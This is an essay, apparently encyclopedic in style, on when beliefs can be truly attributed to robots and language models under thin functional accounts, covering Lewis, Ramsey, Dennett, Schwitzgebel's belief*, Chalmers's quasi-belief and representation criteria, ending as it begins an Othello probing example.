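# Attributing Beliefs to Machines under Deflationary Functional Accounts of Belief

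## What it means to say that a machine believes something

A belief attribution is a statement that a system believes a proposition, for example that a woman believes her train leaves at nine, or that a robot believes the pills are in the drawer. People have long attributed beliefs to each other and to animals, and they now attribute them to machines. Whether the attributions to machines are ever true depends on what believing is. On a deflationary functional account, to believe something is to be in a state that has a few functions, such as representing how things are, feeding inference and guiding action. Other accounts require more, such as consciousness or a humanlike architecture, and on those accounts few or no machines would have beliefs.

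Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday English does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it, in the usual philosophical sense, as the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. A belief need not involve any doubt, and a person can hold it without thinking about it at the time. Most adults, for example, believe they have heads but seldom think about it. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can also hope, fear or doubt that a proposition is true. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, many think that beliefs form a single category because of their role in producing intentional action.

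### The robot and the moved pills

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that assists a nurse. The robot leaves a client's pills in the second drawer on the left, and someone moves them while it is away. When the pills are due the next day, the robot rolls to the drawer. Schwitzgebel adapts this scenario from the "false belief" task in developmental psychology, which tests whether a child expects a person to search for an object where that person last saw it. He observes that it is natural to explain the robot's route by saying that it believes the pills are in the drawer. A more sophisticated robot would also tell people that the pills are there and, on finding the drawer empty, would ask whether someone had moved them or start a search.

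The robot in this story has a record that stands for the pills being in the drawer, and that record has been wrong since the pills were moved; this is called representation. The robot combines the record with others, such as the layout of the room and the hour, to work out where to go. The degree to which a state combines with others in this way is its inferential integration. The robot then goes, because its task is to bring the client the pills, and the record's contribution to that movement is called action production.

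If the pills had stayed in the drawer, their location might have explained the robot's route, because a robot that followed a radio tag in the bottle would also have gone there. But the pills are now in the cupboard, where a tag-following robot would go, so a robot that goes to the drawer must have something inside it that still points to the drawer.

The example also helps distinguish belief from related states, most easily from desire. If the robot believes the pills are in the drawer and they are not, it has made a mistake. If its goal is for the client to have the pills and the client does not have them, the robot has made no mistake but still has something to do. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, while a desire is not in error when the world fails to match it. The two can even concern the same proposition, since a tidying robot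 could have the goal that the pills be in the drawer, which is what the nursing robot believes.

Knowledge requires more than belief. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief, and although Edmund Gettier criticised that analysis in 1963, most later accounts still treat knowledge as a kind of belief. Before the pills are moved, one might say that the robot knows where they are. Afterwards it cannot know that they are in the drawer, because they are not, but we can still say that it "believes" or "thinks" they are.

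A system can store information without believing it. Suppose the robot's maintenance archive contains last week's camera footage, which shows the pills going into the drawer, but no process ever reads it. An engineer could find the pills' location from the archive, but the robot could not act on it. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), theories of representation tend to require both that a state reliably carry information about some feature of the world and that the system use that information in its further processing and behaviour. The archived footage does not meet the second condition. A theory also has to explain how the state could be wrong.

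Beliefs also vary in strength. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how probable a system takes something to be. A robot that treats the drawer as three times as likely to contain the pills as not has a credence of 0.75 that they are there. On the standard treatment, it should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if they are. Philosophers dispute how credence relates to plain belief.

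### True attributions and useful ones

A second robot has no record of where anything is, and its program sends it to the second drawer on the left at eight every morning. A nurse who says that this robot believes the pills are in the drawer will correctly predict where it goes each morning. On a functional account, her statement is still false, because nothing in the robot varies with the location of the pills. If someone had put them in the cupboard in full view of its camera, it would have gone to the drawer anyway. Her statement is useful but not literally true, like "the sun is going down". The attribution is true only if the robot has a state that functions as a belief, and successful prediction is evidence of such a state but is not the same as having one.

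Some philosophers doubt that belief attributions are ever strictly true, even of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms of instrumentalism. On the hard form, there are no beliefs, and talk of them is merely a useful tool. On the soft form, beliefs are real in the way the equator is: a country can truly be said to lie on the equator, even though the equator is not a physical object. Fictionalists liken belief attribution to storytelling. None of these views singles out machines, so anyone who says that a robot's belief is "only a manner of speaking" but a person's is not needs a reason that applies only to the robot.

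### Functional role and Lewis's method of definition

A state's functional role consists of what typically causes it, what it typically causes, and how it combines with other states. Functionalists hold that this role makes a state the mental state it is, just as something is a hard drive because of the role it plays in a computer, whether it is plastic or steel. Philosophers most often mention four causal relations for belief. Attending to a thing in good conditions typically causes the belief that it is as it appears. Reflecting on premises one believes typically causes belief in what plainly follows from them. Wanting a result and believing that an action would bring it about typically causes an intention to act. Believing something typically leads one to assert it when conditions favour sincerity. The pill-fetching robot shows the first three, and it might show the fourth if it had a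 voice.

The list may be circular, because it explains belief partly by desire and intention, which themselves need explaining. The same problem defeated the attempt to define each belief by the behaviour that goes with it. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas help. Likewise, a robot with the same record of the pills but the task of keeping them from the client would behave differently at pill time.

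Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to define all the terms at once. In his example, a detective tells listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. Among other things, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe. The listeners haven't been told who X, Y and Z are, but they understand the names because the story sets out three roles and each name stands for whoever fills its role. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to fit the story, and no other three people do, the listeners must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

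The general method has three steps:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where t₁ to tₙ are the new terms and every other word is already understood.
2. Replace each new term with a variable and put "there exist" in front, which gives ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ]. This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. It asserts that some things or other occupy the roles.
3. Define t₁, …, tₙ as the one and only series of things that makes T true.

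The defining side contains none of the new terms, so there is no circle, even though each role mentions the others.

Lewis then treats common-sense psychology as if it were such a theory. Its sentences are the platitudes everyone knows about how mental states connect with perception, action and one another. A toy version for the robot needs two terms, "belief" and "desire". In this version, there are relations B and D between a system and propositions such that (i) seeing an object put somewhere typically causes the system to stand in B to the proposition that it is there, and (ii) standing in D to an outcome, and in B to the proposition that some action would produce it, typically causes that action. Belief is whatever plays the role of B, and desire is whatever plays the role of D. Lewis treats belief as one state, not a separate state for each proposition, and compares it with temperature,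 which relates objects to numbers as belief relates people to propositions.

Lewis was writing about the human mind and its neural states, but his method does not mention neurons, and he allowed that different states might occupy the same role in different organisms. The method therefore does not rule out in advance that a pattern of voltages in a robot could occupy the role of a belief. It also gives "true" a definite content, since an attribution of belief cannot be true unless something occupies that role. Nothing in the robot with the timer does, so attributing a belief to it is not true. Lewis requires only that most of the platitudes hold, and he lets a term name whatever comes nearest to filling its role, provided that it comes near enough.

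On Lewis's method, either all the mental terms refer to something or none do, and the platitudes cover pain and toothache as well as belief. If a system had to realise all or nearly all of common-sense psychology to have beliefs, a robot that feels no pain might have none. Anyone who wants to credit the robot with beliefs because it performs three functions has to argue that the part of the network containing perception, belief, desire and action can be realised without the rest, which Lewis did not argue. Accounts that require little for belief and accounts that require much disagree, in effect, about how much of the network belief needs.

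### Representationalism, dispositionalism and interpretationism

Theories of belief fall into three broad families, and functionalism is compatible with versions of each.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the role of a belief. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought, and philosophers loosely say that a sentence is in the "belief box" when it is available for inference and planning. Fred Dretske started from simpler systems whose function is to track some feature of the world, and thought that belief requires an integrated set of them, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. A representationalist would want to find out whether the robot believes that the pills are in the drawer by opening it up and looking for the record and the processes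 that read it.

For a dispositionalist, the robot's believing that the pills are in the drawer consists in a characteristic pattern of dispositions, such as to go there for them, to say so when asked, and to show surprise if the drawer is empty. The mechanism behind these dispositions matters only because it sustains them. The usual illustration is Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. Dispositionalists differ over which dispositions count. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise, so he regards a robot without experience as at best an in-between case of a believer. He uses "belief*" for the state that such a robot does have without qualification.

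Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever the best rationalising interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system: from physical law, from its design, and from the "intentional stance", which means ascribing beliefs and desires to it and expecting it to act rationally on them. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict in the first two ways and follows a pattern that the intentional stance captures fairly simply and accurately. The timer robot does not qualify, because we can predict everything it does from its program. The pill-fetching robot might qualify if it copes with enough rooms, drawers and interruptions. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would. Donald Davidson tied interpretation to language, so his account gives little basis for attributing beliefs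 to a robot that cannot speak. Both philosophers accepted that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right.

### Two uses of "deflationary"

The word "deflationary" has two nearly opposite uses in this literature. It can describe an account of belief on which believing requires little, which makes it easier for machines to count as believers. It can also describe the view that machines have no mental states, or that their achievements have some humbler explanation. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use it in the second sense in *Deflating Deflationism*. Their "deflationists" deny that any attribution of mentality to language models is accurate or appropriate, while their "inflationists" accept at least some. Millière and Buckner also use "deflationary" in the second sense, for critics' claims that the models'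 abilities come from memorisation and shallow pattern matching.

Both uses of "deflationary" can appear in a single argument. Grzankowski and colleagues criticise deflationism about language models and defend what they call modest inflationism, partly because, they argue, beliefs and desires are metaphysically undemanding compared with conscious experience. They thus support an inflationary conclusion about machines partly with a deflationary premise about belief. Mölder, in *Belief*, uses the word in a third way to describe Krzysztof Posłajko's "deflationary account of belief's existence", which concerns the sense in which beliefs exist at all, in people as much as in machines.

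From here on, "deflationary" refers to what an account requires for belief. A thin account is a deflationary functional account, and a demanding account adds further requirements.

### How a language model works

Much of the current dispute concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is an artificial neural network that operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It may receive the word "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is one reason models have miscounted its r's. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises those numbers layer by layer based on the other tokens. The values it computes along the way are called activations. At the end, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁,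 …, tokenᵢ₋₁). A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights over a vast body of text so that the model predicts the next token better. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further with examples of good answers and people's rankings of the model's responses. This training does not show that the model only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Researchers have to examine the trained network to learn which functional roles its states occupy.

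The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, and one set of weights can serve many conversations at once. An instance is the model running on one text. If a user types that the pills are now in the cupboard, the activations in that instance change, and its answers probably do too, while the weights and every other instance stay the same. "The model believes that the pills are in the cupboard" may therefore be true of the instance but false of the model in general. Developers also build agents, which are systems that connect a language model to tools such as databases, search engines or a robot's motors. An agent with wheels and a gripper could fetch the pills, whereas a chatbot can only say where they are.

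## Accounts of belief that require little

The pill-fetching robot has a record of where the pills are, draws conclusions from it and acts on it. Some thin accounts require only that the robot behave in the right way, whether or not it has a record. The oldest of these comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who wrote about belief in the 1920s.

### Belief and successful action

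In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Ramsey describes a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because eating them has made it unwell. He suggests that saying the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous means only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Avoiding them is useful to the chicken if they are poisonous but wastes food if they are not, so the proposition it believes is the one whose truth would make its behaviour useful. More generally, on this account, a belief that p is a state that leads to actions that would serve the believer's desires if p were true. Ramsey thought this was a fair account of belief in animals, but he set it aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words.

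The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the idea its usual modern form in 1984. On his account, believing that p consists in a disposition to do what would generally fulfil one's desires, supposing that p and the rest of one's beliefs were true. Desiring that q consists in a disposition to do what would generally bring about q, supposing that one's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which examines whether agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires, classifies this view as narrow dispositionalism because it leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences, which wide dispositionalism includes.

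The formula for belief mentions desire, and the formula for desire mentions belief, so a single action cannot settle what a system believes. An action fits a belief that p and a desire that q if it would tend to bring about q in a world where p is true. The robot's trip to the second drawer fits the belief that the pills are in the drawer and the desire that the client have them. It fits the belief that the pills are in the cupboard and the desire to keep away from them equally well. Further behaviour can rule out the second pair, for example if the robot finds the drawer empty and then searches the cupboard. But an interpreter willing to ascribe odd enough beliefs and desires can always find another pair that fits, so the formulas need a rule for choosing between assignments.

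The robot with the timer also comes close to meeting the formula for belief. It goes to the drawer at eight every morning whatever has happened to the pills, and the trip would serve the goal of fetching them if they were there. The best reply is that this robot has no such goal, since it does nothing else that would help get the pills to the client.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is "sometimes correct if done conservatively", and that people sometimes have no other way to express what they know about its state. The paper gives separate conditions for when an ascription is legitimate and when it is useful. It is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people predict, repair or improve the machine's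 behaviour. The nurse's remark about the timer robot is useful because a colleague can use it to predict where the robot will be at eight. It is not legitimate, because the same remark about a person would also imply that the person would look elsewhere after seeing someone move the pills.

McCarthy also introduced two kinds of definition. The first, a second-order structural definition, states conditions that a whole assignment of beliefs to a machine's states must meet, and leaves open what those states are made of. It can therefore apply to robots of different designs, unlike a definition of one robot's beliefs as whatever is in a certain table in its memory. This resembles Lewis's method, which also specifies a group of mental states by their relations to one another. McCarthy's main condition is a principle of rationality, which says that the right beliefs and goals are those that account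 for as much of the machine's behaviour as possible, assuming it does what it thinks will achieve its goals. The second kind, a definition relative to an approximate theory, allows a word to have a clear meaning within a simplified description of a machine even if nothing in the full description of its circuits corresponds to it.

On Lewis's account, mental terms apply together or not at all, but McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so a machine could have beliefs without love or hate. He reasoned that if people built most human qualities into the definition of a mind, they would conclude that machines have no minds and lose the help of everyday psychology in understanding them. He was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats, an example that critics have used against him ever since.

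### Patterns in behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance rests on the same assumption of rationality. He defended it in *True Believers* (1981), and critics took him to mean that beliefs are convenient fictions. He answered them in *Real Patterns* (1991), which explains what we detect when we use the stance successfully.

Dennett's illustration is a grid of black and white dots, printed as a row of broad black bars with some dots flipped at random. A sender can transmit the picture by giving the colour of every dot, which takes one bit each, or by sending the instruction for drawing the bars and then a list of the exceptions. If a fraction ε of the dots are exceptions, the list needs about H(ε) bits per dot, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). For a grid of 10,000 dots, that is roughly 800 bits when one dot in a hundred is wrong and 4,700 when one in ten is. When half are wrong,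 the list takes 10,000 bits, so describing the bars no longer shortens the message. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Belief attributions can be true in the same way. "It believes the pills are in the drawer and wants to bring them to the client" is a much shorter description of the robot's movements over a morning than a record of every motor current. The description may have exceptions, such as a collision with a trolley, and still capture something real. For the timer robot, "it drives to the second drawer at eight" is just as short and has fewer exceptions, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing.

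Dennett's second illustration shows that the pattern need not correspond to any identifiable part. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid are live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and people have shown how to build a general-purpose computer from such groups, which could play chess. An observer could predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell an enormous number of times. An observer who recognised the chess player could instead ask what move would best protect its king, and would get almost the same prediction with hardly any work, even though inspecting a few cells would not reveal a belief about the king.

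Dennett's view is one form of interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could meet this condition, and that the view differs sharply from those on which such attitudes require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. They ask whether language models are "cultural technologies", which pass on what people have written much as libraries do. A model can produce a new name that seems to refer to something, and it is hard to see how a library could do that. If the model has beliefs and intentions, there is a simple explanation: it can intend the name to refer to that thing. They conclude that interpretationists may accept this explanation.

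Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) defend an account of this kind, which they call objective interpretationism. They aim it at people who grant that a model behaves as if it had beliefs but deny that these are real mental states. The blogger pauldfr drew a similar distinction, and Goldstein replied in a comment with an analogy from geology. He suggests that the existence of tectonic plates consists in the best geological theory including them, and that theory includes them if and only if they help to explain what geologists observe. Psychologists observe behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. Geologists do not call plates "as if" objects, and psychologists have no more reason to say this of beliefs. The theory need not posit structured internal representations.

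In response, pauldfr replied that the two cases may differ. Geologists infer that plates exist because plates cause earthquakes and mountain ranges, so a plate is more than a convenient summary of the evidence. An interpretationist who does not posit internal representations seems to have no comparable cause to offer. Goldstein can answer that a theory may explain behaviour well by describing its pattern, as Dennett's example of the chess player shows. But the analogy with plates does not establish this answer, because plates are causes as well as posits of a good theory. Others think the whole approach is too generous. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems that do not have them.

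### Why architecture might not matter

Schwitzgebel groups interpretationism with several other views under the name superficialism. Superficialism about belief holds that whether an entity believes a proposition depends entirely on some class of readily observed facts about it, and not on deeper facts about how it works. On the versions that count only behaviour, a block of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted as a person with that belief does. (Balsa wood presumably cannot do so, but the point concerns what belief is.)

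Schwitzgebel's own version counts behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive dispositions as the surface. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to avoid buying them, to feel revolted on seeing them, and to conclude that a friend who wears them has poor taste. Cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter further mental states, which Schwitzgebel thinks Lewis's method could in principle define all together in terms of behaviour and experience. Neural states and low-level functional organisation lie below the surface. He compares beliefs to character traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but she is an extravert because she is outgoing, and a creature with another kind of brain could be one too.

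Schwitzgebel's main argument that architecture does not matter uses two imagined friends, Trina and Jordan. They have the same dispositions regarding plaid dungarees, including the same feelings, but Jordan's mind has a radically different internal structure. Suppose people reserved "belief" for minds built like Trina's and said that Jordan only "schmelieves" that the dungarees are hideous. They would still want a word for what the two have in common, for instance to describe new acquaintances whose architecture they did not know. That word would also be the one that mattered for most purposes, because people use belief attributions to learn what someone would do, feel and infer. Schwitzgebel concludes that this broader notion is what people meant by "believe" all along, or what they should have meant.

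The case is persuasive about which notion is more useful, but it is weaker evidence of what "believe" means now. People find it useful to have a word for everything that looks like gold, though "gold" applies to only one element. A philosopher who thinks belief is like gold could accept a broad word that covers both Trina and Jordan and still hold that only Trina believes. Schwitzgebel's phrase "or should have meant" allows for this. He also relies on intuitions about cases, which support his view more directly. He suggests that most people would say an alien believes the dungarees are hideous if it recoils from them and thinks less of anyone who wears them, whatever is inside its head. They would also deny that someone with an ordinary human brain believes this if that person had none of these tendencies.

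Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum objected in 2018 that a scientific account of belief should be based on the cognitive architecture that produces these dispositions. Schwitzgebel does not object to studying that architecture, but he thinks this would give us a science of belief in humans, or in mammals, whereas a general account has to leave room for aliens and future machines. He argues that even a sceptic about machine belief should not rule it out merely because the machine is built differently.

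Jordan has the same feelings as Trina, so the argument does not cover a robot that behaves like Trina but has no experiences, as Schwitzgebel explicitly says. People attribute beliefs partly to keep track of someone's inner life, including surprise, doubt and silent judgements, and he thinks these experiences belong to the pattern that constitutes believing. If someone avoided plaid dungarees but on seeing them felt secret delight, or experienced only the sound of a trumpet, most of us would hesitate to say that she found them hideous. An entity that behaved like a believer but had no conscious experience would have one important part of the pattern and lack another, so he counts it as at best an in-between believer. Schwitzgebel holds this reservation less firmly than superficialism itself, and says he has no strong objection to defending a purely behavioural version on pragmatic grounds.

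Krzysztof Posłajko agrees that dispositions determine when a belief attribution is true, but in his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) he claims that beliefs exist without being real. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski (2025), in their introduction to a journal issue about the book, also titled *Unreal Beliefs*, explain that by "real" he means belonging to a natural kind, a category such as gold that marks a division in nature. Posłajko considers several tests for natural kinds. The strictest, from Lewis, requires that a kind reduce to fundamental physical properties. A more liberal one, from Richard Boyd, requires only a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. He argues that beliefs fail them all. People can still truly say that someone has a belief, just as they can truly say that something is a chair without supposing that chairs are a natural kind. Posłajko (2016) had already described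 a similar moderate anti-realism in *Irrealizm a nastawienia sądzeniowe*, where attributions can be true or false even though the attitudes form no natural kind or have no causal relevance.

In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, a reply to critics in the same issue, Posłajko separates the criteria by which people apply the word "belief" from what they then assume. They apply the word based on a person's dispositions, then infer that the person has a deep, internal state that causes her behaviour. He thinks the attribution can be correct even when the inference is mistaken. If that holds for machines, a nurse who says that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer may be right, and would be wrong only if she added that a stored belief causes it to go there. Schwitzgebel observes that Posłajko's book mentions artificial systems only in passing, so this application is a natural extension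 of Posłajko's view, not one he has defended.

Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, suggests that on something like Dennett's account, belief could be a natural kind after all, with natural selection as the mechanism that holds its typical properties together. It would then be a further question whether training does the same in a machine.

### Belief* and quasi-belief

Because Schwitzgebel expects disputes about machine consciousness to last a long time, he offers belief* for use in the meantime. A system has a belief* that p if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that are definable in terms of behaviour. For a language model he proposes five conditions, which are easiest to follow with an example such as the proposition that Paris is the capital of France:

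1. When a user asks directly, the model consistently answers that Paris is the capital, or something to the same effect.
2. It often produces such text when the proposition bears on something else it is writing, for example when the proposition supports the answer to another question.
3. It rarely denies the proposition or writes what would read as an admission of ignorance about it. It also rarely denies what plainly follows from the proposition and its other beliefs*.
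4. When the proposition and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to the text ahead, the model commonly states the implication or enters a state that makes it easier to state later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against the proposition.

Words such as "often" and "rarely" make the conditions vague. Schwitzgebel counts this as an advantage because ordinary attributions of belief and character are vague too. An attribution of belief* need only be good enough for its purpose.

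Conditions 3 and 4 require some inference, but none of the five mentions movement, desires or feelings. The conditions can still be hard to meet. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic language model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then wrote that the element must have atomic number 27 and that this was iron. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and gave cobalt as its final answer. On other occasions it gave the right answer at once. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes chose waffles over eggs and sometimes eggs over waffles. Schwitzgebel concluded that these models probably had no beliefs* on such matters, although they might well have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France. His examples concern models from early 2025, and the conditions have to be checked again for each new model and each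 subject.

David Chalmers, another philosopher of mind, has two similar devices. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to be able to read off an AI system's attitudes to propositions from its internal workings and behaviour. He notes that if a system represents an earthquake, it matters greatly for safety whether the system takes the earthquake to have happened or has it as a goal. Because many people would object that only something with a mind can believe or desire anything, he proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which include goals and models of the world and do not by definition require a mind. Researchers can study these first and leave the question of whether the system has genuine beliefs to a separate project.

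The second device is quasi-belief, which Chalmers uses in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* to describe the systems that people converse with. A system quasi-believes that p when its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, would qualify it as a believer that p. He defines quasi-desire in the same way. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of what belief is, whereas Chalmers stipulates it as the meaning of a new word. He can therefore say that language models have quasi-beliefs without taking a position on whether they have beliefs.

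The term "quasi-belief" is useful in practice. A programmer may need to know whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Linux or for Windows, because the two require different library calls. She can ask what it quasi-believes without getting into an argument about machine minds. Chalmers considers the objection that models are too erratic to interpret at all, and answers that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on some subjects.

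A system that has quasi-beliefs or beliefs* may also have real beliefs. A woman who believes that her train leaves at nine also quasi-believes it, because her behaviour supports that interpretation, and she will normally believe* it too. "The model has quasi-beliefs" therefore does not mean "the model has only quasi-beliefs", which also denies that the model has real beliefs and so needs a separate argument.

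In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) finds it unsatisfying that Chalmers's definition is neutral on whether a system has actual beliefs. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about its users. Congdon feels that a language model differs from ELIZA in kind, not just in degree, and thinks philosophers must eventually determine whether it has actual beliefs. Chalmers left that question open by design, so the complaint does not show that his definition is faulty. It does illustrate how little we learn about a system from being told only that it has some quasi-belief. It is more useful to know which quasi-beliefs the system has and how widely they hold across its behaviour.

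### The shared argument and where it stops

When people use a thin account to argue that a machine has a belief, they reason in roughly this way:

1. To believe that p is to have a state, or to show a pattern of behaviour, that plays role R.
2. This machine has a state, or shows a pattern of behaviour, that plays role R with respect to p.
3. Therefore, this machine believes that p.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Cases such as Trina and Jordan are relevant to premise 1, which is a claim about the nature of belief. Premise 2 is about a particular machine, so supporting it takes evidence about that machine, and R determines what counts as evidence. If R includes moving about in a shared environment, the robot can satisfy it but a model that only produces text cannot, however consistent its answers are. The table lists what each account includes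 in R and what a system has if it meets the conditions.

| Account | Representation? | Inference? | Action? | Desires? | Consciousness? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Belief |
| McCarthy | No particular kind | Depends on the conditions chosen | Yes | Yes, as goals | No | Belief |
| Dennett | No particular kind | Yes, as part of rationality | Yes | Yes | No | Belief |
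| Goldstein and Lederman | No structured kind | If the best theory of behaviour includes it | Yes | Yes | No | Belief |
| Posłajko | No | Dispositions to think | Dispositions to behave | Not separately | Unsettled for machines | Belief, but no natural kind |
| Schwitzgebel, belief | No | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Yes, for full belief | Belief |
| Schwitzgebel, belief* | No | Yes | Yes, but text can be enough | Not separately | No | Substitute |
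| Chalmers, quasi-belief | No | As far as interpretation needs it | Yes | Yes, as quasi-desires | No | Substitute |

Dennett would accept the argument for any machine whose behaviour has the right pattern. Goldstein and Lederman would also accept it, but they apply it to the agent in each conversation and not to the model as a whole. McCarthy would accept it for one mental quality at a time, and he would not infer from a machine's beliefs that it has other mental qualities. Ramsey's example of the chicken supports the argument for beliefs shown in action, but he did not offer the same account of beliefs that people put into words, which are the kind most like those a language model would have. Posłajko could accept the conclusion as true and would object only if someone inferred from it that the machine contains a discrete inner cause of its behaviour.

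Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without committing themselves to one account of R. *AI Wellbeing* surveys dispositionalist, interpretationist and representationalist theories and reports that almost all of them suggest that language agents can have beliefs and desires. This makes the conclusion less dependent on any single theory, although a reader who thinks that belief requires consciousness will not be persuaded by the number of theories that do not require it. Grzankowski and colleagues start from the fact that people readily attribute beliefs to language models. They argue that if belief is metaphysically undemanding, this practice gives a defeasible reason (one that further evidence could overturn) to accept the attributions.

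Schwitzgebel rejects premise 1 for any R that leaves out experience. If belief* replaces belief, he accepts the premise, because it is then true by definition, and the conclusion becomes that the machine believes* that p. Chalmers's version works the same way with quasi-belief. Concluding that the machine believes that p requires a further premise, that whatever believes* or quasi-believes something also believes it. For quasi-belief, that premise is interpretationism. Interpretationists will grant it, but philosophers who think that belief requires consciousness or a certain architecture will deny it. So no amount of evidence that a language model has quasi-beliefs can settle their disagreement, because both sides can accept all of it.

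Chalmers suspects that part of the disagreement is verbal. He thinks there are several notions close to belief, which one could label belief₁, belief₂ and so on, and that people who argue over which of them is really belief may be arguing partly about a word. Even after they agree to use one of these notions, they may still disagree about which systems have the state it describes.

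## Does the system have to represent what it believes?

If behaviour is all that matters, Schwitzgebel's block of balsa wood could have beliefs without containing anything that represents what it believes. Representationalists deny this. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can agree that real believers contain representations, but they do not count this as part of what it is to believe.

The dispute affects what counts as evidence that a machine has a belief. If belief is a pattern of behaviour, a language model with the right pattern has the belief, and studying its activations can only help explain how it produces the pattern. If belief requires a representation, the model might give all the right answers and still lack the belief, because something else inside it produces them. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*,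 representationalists usually list the functions of a belief, pick out a state inside the model, and check whether the state performs those functions. To do this, they need to know what makes a state a representation.

### Information, use and error

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) reviews several ways of defining what it is to carry information. Dretske held that a state carries the information that p if and only if P(p | state) = 1, provided that certain background conditions hold. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable.

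On any of these definitions, far too many things carry information. The Eiffel Tower's location is a perfect record of the fact that the tower is in Paris, but the tower does not represent that fact, let alone believe it, partly because nothing in the tower uses the record. A thermostat is different because the bend of its metal strip carries information about the temperature and also switches the heating on and off.

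The tower's location also cannot be wrong about where the tower is, whereas a thermostat can be wrong about the temperature, as when someone holds a candle under it and it turns off the heating in a cold room. Dretske's definition of information rules out such mistakes, since a state that carries the information that p guarantees that p. He therefore proposed that a state represents that p if it carried the information that p when the system finished learning to have that state. Afterwards, the state can occur when p is false, as the robot's record does once someone has moved the pills.

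Harding (2023) turned these ideas into three criteria for a state inside a language model. The state must carry information about some property, the model must use the state in the right way for its task, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the simple example of grammatical number. After the word "People", a model is more likely to predict "are" than "is". Suppose researchers find a state that marks the word as plural and edit it to mark the word as singular. If the model then prefers "is", it was using the state, and the edited state misrepresents the word.

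### Reading a game board from a model's activations

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board with black and white discs. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a player needs to know the current colour of the discs to tell which moves are legal.

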